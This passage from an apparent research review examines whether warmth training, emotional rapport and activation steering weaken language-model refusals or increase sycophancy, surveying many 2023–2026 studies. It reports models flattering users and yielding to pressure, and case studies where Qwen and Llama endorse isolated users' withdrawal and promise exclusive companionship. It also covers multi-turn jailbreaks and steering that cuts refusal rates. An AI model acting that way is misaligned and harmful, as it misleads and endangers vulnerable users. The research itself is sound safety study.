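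Nobody has shown that casting the model as the client weakens its refusals. Despite the phrase "Psychometric Jailbreaks" in their paper's subtitle, Khadangi and colleagues obtained self-descriptions from ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and they leave the effect on refusals to future experiments. Their interviews included unrelated tasks, such as working out a train's speed or summarising *Cinderella*, and the models fully completed 687 of 800, or 85.9%. The tasks were harmless, and the researchers had no comparison with the same tasks given without an interview, so the figure doesn't show whether the client role made the models more or less compliant.

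The psychiatrist who spent 20 hours with Claude noted no unethical or antisocial behaviour. That is mildly reassuring, since some of the conversations lasted four to six hours in total, but the sessions were meant to assess personality, and Anthropic mentions no forbidden requests in its account of them. Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 no tasks.

Treating the model as the client could plausibly weaken its refusals, because researchers who measure models' internal activity have found that demands for self-reflection move them away from their assistant character. It could also strengthen refusals, because a model that talks about its constraints adds statements of its own rules to the transcript. ChatGPT wrote that "refusal is exactly what I'm supposed to do" while describing its guilt about turning people away. Yang and colleagues found that models complied less often when the transcript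 already contained a refusal of the same request, and a general statement like ChatGPT's might have a similar but weaker effect.

Gemini's life story describes testers who befriended it before attacking, and concludes that "warmth is often a trap". The clean test described earlier could show which influence is stronger, using an unemotional interview about the model's training as the neutral control.

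## Does a model trained to be warm also refuse less?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as before, but they made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with mistaken users. The tests used single messages, so they don't show how a warm model behaves after a long emotional conversation.

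### How models learn to agree

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in the comparisons that developers use for training. They took pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, described each pair by 23 features, and estimated how well each feature predicted which reply people had found more helpful. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though truthful replies also had an advantage.

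Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a reward model learns it. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and judges pick that one 55% of the time. The loss function described earlier is lowest when the reward model scores the agreeable reply ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 points higher. Because the reward model gives the same scores every time, it ranks the agreeable reply first in every such pair, even though judges picked the other reply 45% of the time. Training on those rankings pushes the chat model towards agreement.

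*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this explanation. It analysed three collections of preference data, including Anthropic's, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the strongest preferences for validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore depends on the topic, the claim and how researchers collect the judgements.

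User feedback can add to the pressure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that training had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Someone can rate encouragement to quit a job, for example, long before finding out whether quitting was wise. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, as quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

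In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and acknowledges that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. The episode shows that a company can accidentally make a widely used model sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because the problems OpenAI described were that the model agreed with users and gave bad advice.

### Sycophancy in recent models

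Sycophancy remains common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which simply stating a wrong opinion led models to agree 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and pressed for a preferred answer. A model failed if, for example, it said that a colleague's missed deadline didn't prove bad intent, then called the delay deliberate because the user insisted. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The rates in everyday use are probably lower, because the researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and, if a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one.

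In these conversations, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, compared with the 80% expected if failures were equally likely at all five replies. The scenarios also gave the user more arguments and pressure to use as the conversation went on, so the 94% figure isn't strong evidence of gradual wearing down.

Pulipaka and colleagues scored coldness separately from sycophancy, by checking whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, was also the coldest, failing this check in 26.4% of the scenarios. When the researchers instructed Gemini to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its rate of failing to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both honesty and proportionate warmth, however, cut sycophancy by about half or more in four models without making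 them colder. These results come from instructions, so they are only weak evidence of what happens when a developer trains a model to be warm.

### Five models made warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tried to change a model's tone without changing its knowledge. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend while preserving the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

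To check that the models had become warmer, they used a measure that works roughly like this:

warmth = log P(reply | "My friend said") − log P(reply | "The stranger said")

The probabilities come from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A reply scores higher if it reads more like something a friend would say, and the full measure includes other relationships, such as mentor and enemy. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

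The researchers tested each model before and after this training on trivia, common misconceptions, medical exam questions and conspiracy theories. Error rates rose by 4.9 points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on the medical questions. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example in which a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history and claimed that declassified US documents supported the escape.

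The researchers then added to each question a sentence or two about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, but sycophancy accounts for only part of it, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user stated no belief. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a gap of 7.6 points without a stated belief and 11.0 points with one, averaged over all the added sentences. The wrong belief therefore widened the gap by about 3.4 points.

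The paper's abstract reports a much larger increase in errors, 10 to 30 points. Detailed results in the earlier version suggest where this figure comes from. The table shows how many percentage points each model's error rate rose after warmth training, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | Sadness | Closeness | Wrong belief | Sadness and wrong belief | Closeness and wrong belief |
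|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 27.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |

The five models and 18 ways of wording the question made 90 combinations. The rise was at least 10 points in a little over a third of them, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen, and the largest rise was 27.5 points. So "10 to 30 points" seems to describe the worse combinations, while 7.43 is the better estimate for an ordinary question. On questions without a stated belief, sadness widened the gap in three models but not in Mistral-Small or GPT-4o.

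### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the new text, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same conversations, with direct and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did worse than the cold ones in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

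Answer length explains little of the effect. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals. Each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the difference in length would account for about half a point. When the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

The warm models kept their general abilities, matching the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. Using a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training. On plain questions, the prompt made Qwen 4.1 points less accurate and Llama 70B 4.4 points more accurate.

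Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the Oxford study did not compare its warm models with models trained on the same conversations in their original tone ("plain training"). They ran that comparison on three models of about 8 billion parameters each, using 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. Accuracy on common misconceptions fell by 3 to 9 points after plain training and by 2 to 9 points after warm training. On trivia, warm training reduced accuracy more than plain training in two models and less in the third. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not to warmth.

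The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Oxford group trained cold versions of only its larger models and GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily, and used about ten times as many conversations. In small models, much of the loss may come from fine-tuning of any kind. Training the larger ones on cold replies to the same conversations did little harm, so the conversations alone can't explain why the warm versions got worse. A control trained on replies with their original tone would still be useful for these models, because training on direct answers may itself improve accuracy.

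### Refusals of openly harmful requests

The Oxford study measured refusals with AdvBench, a standard set of openly harmful requests. The 2025 version gives the share that each model refused:

| Model | Original | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 98.5% |

Any general weakening of refusals would be hard to see in four of these five models, because they refused nearly everything. If warmth training lowered a model's log-odds of refusing by 0.7, a refusal rate of 99% would fall only to 98%, but a rate of 60% would fall to 43%. Mistral-Small is therefore the most informative of the five. Its refusal rate hardly changed, even though it refused only about half the requests and the rate could easily have moved.

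If models learn agreeableness from comparisons between replies, training them to be warm should cause more mistakes but leave refusals unchanged. But Ibrahim and colleagues also sorted the original conversations into six types, one of which was refusals, and sampled equally from each, partly to avoid accidentally teaching the models to comply. The training therefore included examples of declining in a warm tone. A company that trained a companion chatbot only on affectionate talk might get a different result.

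Warmth training did change how often the models refused less dangerous questions. Llama 70B's refusals fell from 633 to 50 on 14,000 medical prompts, and Llama 8B's fell from 708 to 56. Mistral-Small's refusals rose from 177 to 559 across the four factual tests. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so some of the change may reflect new wording. Refusing an exam question also isn't necessarily the right response. Still, a stable AdvBench score doesn't guarantee that a model is equally cautious elsewhere.

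Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, state more boldly that warmth training makes models more susceptible to jailbreaks, but their results are mixed. They repeated the Oxford recipe on four small models and also tried warm rewrites of mental health conversations and an existing collection of empathetic dialogues. The table shows the change in compliance with 300 harmful requests, in percentage points.

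| Model | Warm rewrites | Warm mental health rewrites | Empathetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | +13.7 | −14.3 | +22.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +8.7 | +23.0 | +35.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −24.7 | +1.7 | +28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −39.3 | −34.7 | −4.7 |

The Llama model complied with about 95% of the requests before any of this training, so its refusals could not weaken much. In the other three models, training on the empathetic dialogues weakened refusals much more than training on the warm rewrites. One likely reason is that ordinary sympathetic conversation contains few examples of declining dangerous requests. But Cheung and Yang had no control trained on plain dialogues, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unemotional data also weakened refusals.

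Their measurements are also rough. The untuned Qwen model complied with about 40% of the requests in two of the experiments and 51% in the third, so a change of ten points may mean little. The scoring program counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so it would miss a warm model's refusal if the wording was unusual. It could also count a reply as a refusal because it contained "I'm sorry" as an expression of sympathy, even if the model then complied.

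Shi and colleagues compared warm and plain training on the same conversations, using GPT-4o to judge whether replies to 700 risky prompts were safe. Llama gave safe replies 81% of the time before fine-tuning, 84% after plain training and 79% after warm training. For Qwen, the figures were 93%, 87% and 89%, and for the DeepSeek model 90%, 89% and 86%. Warm training lowered the rate by two to four percentage points in all three models, but plain training lowered Qwen's by six. The evidence so far suggests that warmth training has at most a small effect on refusals of explicit requests, and the choice of training examples can matter more than their tone.

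### Claims of closeness

In the Oxford study, expressing closeness to the model did not significantly change the accuracy gap. The gap was 6.9 points when users said something like that they could let their guard down with the model, and 7.4 points on questions without added context. It should have widened if warm models give way to people who treat them as friends. Expressing sadness had a much larger effect, perhaps because people who comfort someone sad often avoid contradicting them, whereas close friends can also be blunt.

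This finding comes from questions on which the user stated no belief. When the user also stated a wrong belief, adding closeness widened the gap in all five models, by about 1 to 4 points. Anger had a similar average effect, so the effect may not be specific to closeness, and the regressions in the 2025 version didn't test this combination. The original models' error rates on questions with a wrong belief were also about 1 to 4 points higher when the user claimed closeness. So closeness may make a model slightly more likely to leave a user's error uncorrected, even without warmth training.

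Shi and colleagues found that emotional wording had little overall effect on how safely models replied to risky prompts. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to the prompts and tested six models, two originals and their fine-tuned versions. The average rate of safe replies changed by no more than 5 points in any model. Happy wording produced the lowest rate, or tied for it, in all six, while angry and desperate wording made the DeepSeek models safer. Models may respond more cautiously to distress and be more likely to treat cheerful requests as harmless.

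### From one message to a long conversation

A single message containing a sentence about trust is a poor test of what an hour of confiding might do. In the AdvBench test, a model's warmth could affect only its reply to the harmful request. In a long conversation, a warm model's earlier agreements and refusals are also in the transcript it reads before answering that request, so they can influence the answer too.

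What matters for rapport is whether warmth training does more damage after a long conversation than it does in a single message:

extra weakening = [R(original, long) − R(warm, long)] − [R(original, single) − R(warm, single)]

where R is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the second bracket is close to zero. The first could still be large, and their experiment can't show whether it is. In training, their four open models also read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 750 words, so a long emotional exchange would be unlike anything they saw while learning to be warm.

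Someone who has confided in a model all evening is also more likely to ask for a promise, a diagnosis or approval of a risky plan than to ask an AdvBench question. Developers have probably done less to train models to refuse these requests firmly, and the simulated patients often obtained such promises.

Cheung and Yang included a small pilot with longer conversations. The model trained on warm rewrites gave forbidden content in 3 of 50 conversations (6%), and a model trained with their alternative method did so in 1 of 50 (2%). The pilot had no untuned model for comparison. The one transcript they print is a series of technical questions with no emotional content.

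Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) did use emotional conversations in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, but with an OpenAI voice model that they had not trained to be warmer. They wrote 38 scripts in which the user starts with practical questions, then confides a secret and says that talking to the model feels different from talking to people. In the seventh message, the user asks the model to check in every day or to be their therapist. The model accepted in 58% of the conversations when replying in speech and 63% when replying in text, a difference of only two scripts.

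The model's replies gradually became warmer over the conversation, but it made almost no such commitments in the first three turns and only a few more by the sixth. Kim and colleagues infer that the request, rather than accumulated warmth, explains the jump at the seventh turn. The timing can't confirm this, because a model is unlikely to agree to be someone's therapist before anyone asks. The study had no condition in which the user made the same request in the first message, so it is unclear how much the earlier confiding contributed, if at all.

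A direct test would compare four versions of one model (original, plainly fine-tuned, cold and warm) in the same emotional conversation, ending with the same request. Researchers would need to run it two ways. If every version reads an identical transcript, any difference must come from how the versions handle the final request. If each version writes its own replies, the result also reflects how a warm model changes the conversation before the request arrives, which is what a real user would encounter.

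## What changes inside a model during an emotional conversation?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that emotional conversations moved the internal activity of three models away from their usual assistant character, while conversations about code hardly moved it. How far a model moved depended mainly on the user's latest message, which counts against the idea that trust slowly builds up inside the model. They found a moderate link between this movement and harmful answers, but they measured that link using role-playing instructions rather than emotional conversations.

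### How researchers read a model's activity

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers. For each token, each layer calculates a long list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models, has 80 layers, and each list contains thousands of numbers.

Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. If a model's activations for sad passages cluster in one place and those for other passages cluster elsewhere, the step from the second average to the first is a direction that tracks sadness. To see how strongly a new text activates it, they calculate

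score = (h · v) / |v|

where h is the list of activations, v is the direction, h · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (4, 3) when it acted as an assistant and (0, 0) when it played other characters. The direction from the characters to the assistant would be (4, 3), with a length of 5. The assistant would score 5, the average character would score 0, and activations of (2, 4) would score 4, most of the way to the assistant. But activations of (5, 0) would also score 4, so two quite different states can get the same score.

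A score shows only that some activity and some behaviour occur together. Researchers use a method called steering to test whether the activity affects the behaviour. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing and check whether the replies change. Researchers had found directions for single traits such as sycophancy, known as persona vectors, before Lu and colleagues extended the method to whole characters.

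### Building the Assistant Axis

They compiled a list of 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from editors and consultants to ghosts and leviathans. For each role they wrote five sets of instructions and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They discarded replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They also collected replies to the same questions from the model as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

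axis = average for the default assistant − average for the fully adopted roles

Any two groups of replies would differ somewhat, so Lu and colleagues checked whether this difference was important. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, analysts and consultants. The default assistant was close to one end, and the axis pointed in roughly the same direction.

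Much of this structure comes from pre-training. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions were nearly identical before and after the model was trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two purely pre-trained models towards the assistant end, the models more often continued "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant, and more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful.

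In Qwen 3 32B, a component separate from the assistant axis seemed to run from empathetic characters, such as caregivers and counselors, to blunt ones, such as hackers and spies. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so a model could become more like the counselors without becoming less like an assistant. Lu and colleagues put a question mark after their label for this component, but the result suggests that warmth and persona drift are different.

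### Which conversations move a model?

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama with no system prompt. Another AI model played the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks about emotional problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

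All three models stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations but drifted well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the coding conversations could run for just as many turns.

Warmth can't explain all of it either. The messages that caused drift fell into four groups:

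- confessions of vulnerability, such as a user describing how their hands shook in a pottery class
- demands that the model reflect on its own workings
- demands that it describe what its experience is like
- requests to write in a particular author's voice

Some of these were impatient rather than kind. One user complained that the model was "still hedging".

The experiment didn't vary warmth separately from subject matter. A user who confides in a model gives it a different task than a programmer does, and comforting someone may call for a different manner. A neutral control would separate the two, for example by comparing a brisk conversation about code with an affectionate one.

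### Does the movement build up?

Lu and colleagues found that a user's message predicts the model's position on the Assistant Axis in its next reply much better than it predicts how far the model has moved since its previous reply. This is the most important result for the idea that rapport gradually wears a model down. They turned about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used these to predict both position and movement. R², the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for position but only 0.10 for movement.

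Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicts how far a model is from its assistant character better than it predicts how much that distance has just changed. If every sympathetic message pushed the model a little further away and the pushes added up, the latest message should predict the change well, while the distance would also depend on every earlier push.

A much simpler account fits both figures. Imagine that the model's position depends only on the latest message, apart from random variation. If the message explains a share s of the variation in position, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of ρ, then the share of the change that it explains is

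R² for change = s(1 − ρ)² / (2(1 − sρ))

With s = 0.65, near the middle of the observed range, and ρ = 0.55, this comes to 0.10. The change is hard to predict because it also depends on the previous message and contains the random variation of two replies instead of one. So the figures can be explained without assuming that trust accumulates inside the model.

They don't rule it out, however. Lu and colleagues point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. People rarely open with their most painful secret, and a simulated user who follows the same pattern will write differently in turn 12 than in turn 1. Gradual disclosure could therefore still matter because the user's messages become more intimate, rather than because the model becomes more attached.

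The high R² may also be largely due to the mix of topics. Messages about software and grief are easy to tell apart, and the two kinds of conversation had very different average positions. Within a single emotional conversation, the latest message might predict the model's position much less well. A direct test would be to send an intimate message from late in a conversation both with and without the preceding turns. If the model's position were the same both times, the earlier turns would have had no effect on it.

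In the Ghent experiment, small talk made models more likely to give in to an identically worded challenge, so a model's behaviour can depend on earlier turns as well as the latest message. Either the earlier turns also affect a model's position on the axis, or friendly talk makes models easier to persuade in some way that the axis doesn't capture.

Some drift is easy to reverse, at least in small tasks. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a small Llama model that gradually broke a word limit as the user made conflicting style requests, then complied again after one reminder. The example shows that a gradual decline needn't leave a lasting change, though staying within a word limit is very different from staying honest with someone in distress.

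### Where conversations between models settle

Conversations can also drift because each party picks up the other's habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model. They looked for attractors, patterns that conversations settle into whatever the topic. They measured the text of the replies, not the models' activations.

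When a model talked to a copy of itself, the replies moved towards a style typical of that model. When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had talked to itself. Some models moved much more than others. On a scale from 0 (keeping its own final style) to 1 (fully adopting its partner's), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Flattery also spread, with models praising their partners more when talking to GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite or Qwen 3.5 than when talking to themselves.

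This suggests that a flattering user could draw some models into flattery and have little effect on others. But nobody in these debates was distressed, and Ko and Geiping didn't include harmful requests. A model can also match its partner's style without giving way, as Grok did when its replies became similar in style to its opponents' while it kept its assigned position.

### From drift to harmful answers

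Lu and colleagues tested the link between drift and harm in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model, instructed to play one of the 275 roles, answered a harmless question. In the second, it received a harmful request. They combined each role with ten opening questions, giving 2,750 openings, and followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests.

The further an opening had moved the model from its assistant character, the more often it answered the harmful requests. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so distance from that character accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Models close to their assistant character very rarely gave them.

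Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers, so distance alone did not determine what a model would do. Two characters can have the same score and differ in other respects, as the activations (2, 4) and (5, 0) do. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant character makes it possible, but not certain, that a model will take on harmful traits.

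The effect of rapport therefore depends on which character a model drifts towards. A model that has spent an hour comforting someone may be closer to the angel than to the demon. It might still refuse to explain how to build a weapon, but promise never to leave the user. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the model was assigned its role, and a model told to play a demon is following instructions when it gives harmful answers. Sending the same 440 requests after therapy-like conversations would have been a much closer test, but Lu and colleagues didn't do this.

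One of their case studies suggests that refusals can recover as a model returns to its assistant character. Qwen began by playing a dishonest financial broker and answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and Qwen's activity gradually moved back into the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. Returning to the assistant's range was therefore not enough to make it refuse every time. Its earlier compliance, still in the transcript, may have contributed, since experiments by Yang and colleagues found that earlier compliance made further compliance more likely.

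### Two isolated users

Two other case studies involved users who confided in a model and withdrew from other people. In the first, someone told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen presented itself as a listener, supported the user's plan to cut themselves off, and promised to stay with them forever. In the second, Llama was cautious at first, but later claimed a special bond with a user who was becoming attached to it and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Both models missed signs that the user might be in danger.

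The models' scores on the Assistant Axis fell as these conversations went on. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with activation capping, which keeps a model's activity within its normal range on the axis, the models were still supportive but encouraged contact with other people. That is evidence that the drift helped cause the harmful replies.

The conversations are illustrations, and the people or models playing the users were trying to bring out worrying behaviour, so they don't show how often such failures occur. The conversations also involve promises of exclusive companionship and approval of a dangerous plan, not requests the model would normally refuse. The users' messages became more desperate from turn to turn, so the steady fall in the scores is compatible with the result about the latest message.

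### Does a model have a lasting mood?

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations to find a direction for each emotion.

These directions tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage and the words about to follow, rather than a mood that the model carried through the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a program to detect such a mood from dialogues in which characters hid or didn't express their feelings. It did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model probably represents it in a more complicated way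 or reconstructs it from the earlier text when needed.

Earlier words can still affect a model without creating a lasting mood. In one test, a user wrote that their marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Just before Claude's reply, the direction for happiness was much more active in the version with the good marriage, because Claude had taken the earlier remark into account.

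In all eight scenarios where the user's feelings differed from those expected in the reply, the "loving" direction became more active as Claude prepared to respond. One of these users had just complained that Claude's last answer was useless, so Claude can start preparing a caring reply even when the user isn't friendly.

The same direction also affects honesty. Steering Claude towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally disputed this politely and suggested a way to test it. It called the paintings a profound gift when steered towards "loving", and disputed the claim more bluntly when steered away. So warmth causes sycophancy, at least when researchers change the model's internal activity directly.

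But high activity in the loving direction didn't always lead to agreement. Sofroniew and colleagues gave both the finished Claude and its purely pre-trained version a message from a user who had stopped talking to family and friends in favour of the AI. The loving direction was highly active in both. The pre-trained version expressed some concern but said it was honoured by the user's trust and spoke of their "special connection". The finished model told the user plainly that it was worried.

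In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) questions how closely these patterns resemble human emotion. Each emotion has a consistent pattern in Claude, but neuroscientists find that the brain activity behind a human emotion varies. Human emotion also changes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while studies of Claude have mainly shown changes in its output. These differences don't undermine the steering results, which are about how the directions affect the model's behavior, whether or not it feels anything.

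### Calm, excitement and refusal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, tested refusals directly. They divided emotion into valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated or excited. They then steered three small open models along each direction. On a standard set of harmful requests, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards higher arousal made it refuse less often:

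| Steering | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Strongly towards calm | 93.5% |
| Slightly towards calm | 90.0% |
| None | 86.5% |
| Slightly towards excitement | 82.5% |
| Strongly towards excitement | 59.5% |

Qwen3 14B's refusals also fell, but only from 89.5% to 67.0%, and with much stronger steering. Higher arousal also made Llama agree more often with the user's stated opinions. Changing valence affected refusal and agreement less consistently.

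Sun and colleagues think that arousal affects refusals partly by changing how likely the model is to use particular words. Llama used "I can't" in 77% of its refusals and never when it complied. Words typical of refusals lie towards the calm and unpleasant side of the model's emotional space, so steering towards excitement makes them less likely. When the researchers prevented the model from updating the probabilities of 21 of these words as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Doing the same with random words had no effect. If this explanation is right, emotion can change whether a model refuses without changing its judgement of how dangerous the request is.

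That would be a problem for developers, but it doesn't support the usual worry about counseling, because a counselor's manner is calm and, on this account, calm should strengthen refusals. When Sun and colleagues put negative emotional sentences before requests, the sentences moved the model's activity towards the calm and unpleasant side, and the one with the largest effect raised refusals by 30%. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that cheerful wording tended to make replies less safe than desperate wording did. A user who shares exciting news might therefore weaken refusals more than one who quietly shares something sad, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this over a conversation.

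The Llama results also conflict with those from Claude in one respect. Steering towards "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering towards low arousal made Llama less so. The two directions differ because calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal. The tests differed too, since Llama chose among fixed answers to opinion questions and Claude wrote freely to users with unlikely beliefs. For now, we can't infer from one model how a soothing conversation will affect another.

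### Does the model stop seeing the harm?

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found that the internal signal distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones became clearer during multi-turn jailbreaks of three small models. If the conversations had convinced the models that the requests were innocent, this signal should have faded. It was only weakly related to the signal that distinguished successful attempts from failed ones.

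So a model may register that a conversation is harmful and still comply. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models comply because they reasonably infer a harmless purpose. But Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that the later messages in these conversations may have been more explicit. They also didn't test the effect of changing the signals, and the conversations weren't designed to build rapport. A model might process an hour of sincere confiding quite differently.

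### Can a fixed direction measure a changing conversation?

A direction's meaning can change during a conversation, although all these studies assume that it stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind showed this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones, then replayed conversations in which an AI discussed its own consciousness or made claims about spiritual energy. The direction reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, so that false answers scored as true, but it still separated true from false answers fairly well for general science questions.

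When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with each turn. This looks more like role-playing than a lasting change of belief, and it fits the finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the user's latest message. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect, so the content alone wasn't enough, and the model seems to have needed a role to play.

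Lampinen and colleagues didn't test the Assistant Axis. But if a direction for truth can reverse within a conversation, a score on the axis might sometimes fall because the direction's meaning has changed rather than the model's character. Lu and colleagues partly guarded against this by showing that steering and capping alter what models write. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study of how models play characters, built a similar direction but used it only as a measuring scale, without treating it as the assistant's one true direction.

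The choice of models and the use of simulated users also limit the results. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B were not leading models when Lu and colleagues studied them, and none reasoned in writing before answering (the researchers had switched that mode off in Qwen). A model that first considers how to respond to a distressed person might drift less, or its reasoning might lead it into a new role. People checked that the simulated conversations seemed natural, but real users may confide more slowly, change the subject or ask practical questions, which tended to bring the models back to their assistant character.

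Language may also matter. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured how strongly a model's activity expressed the assistant character in different languages. The average score was 47 in languages with plenty of training text and 20 in languages with little. The direction that represents the assistant character also differed more from the English one in languages with little training text, so the scores are not perfectly comparable. If the lower scores do reflect a weaker assistant character, a model may start closer to the edge of its normal range when someone confides in it in one of these languages.

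## What training could keep a model warm and still firm?

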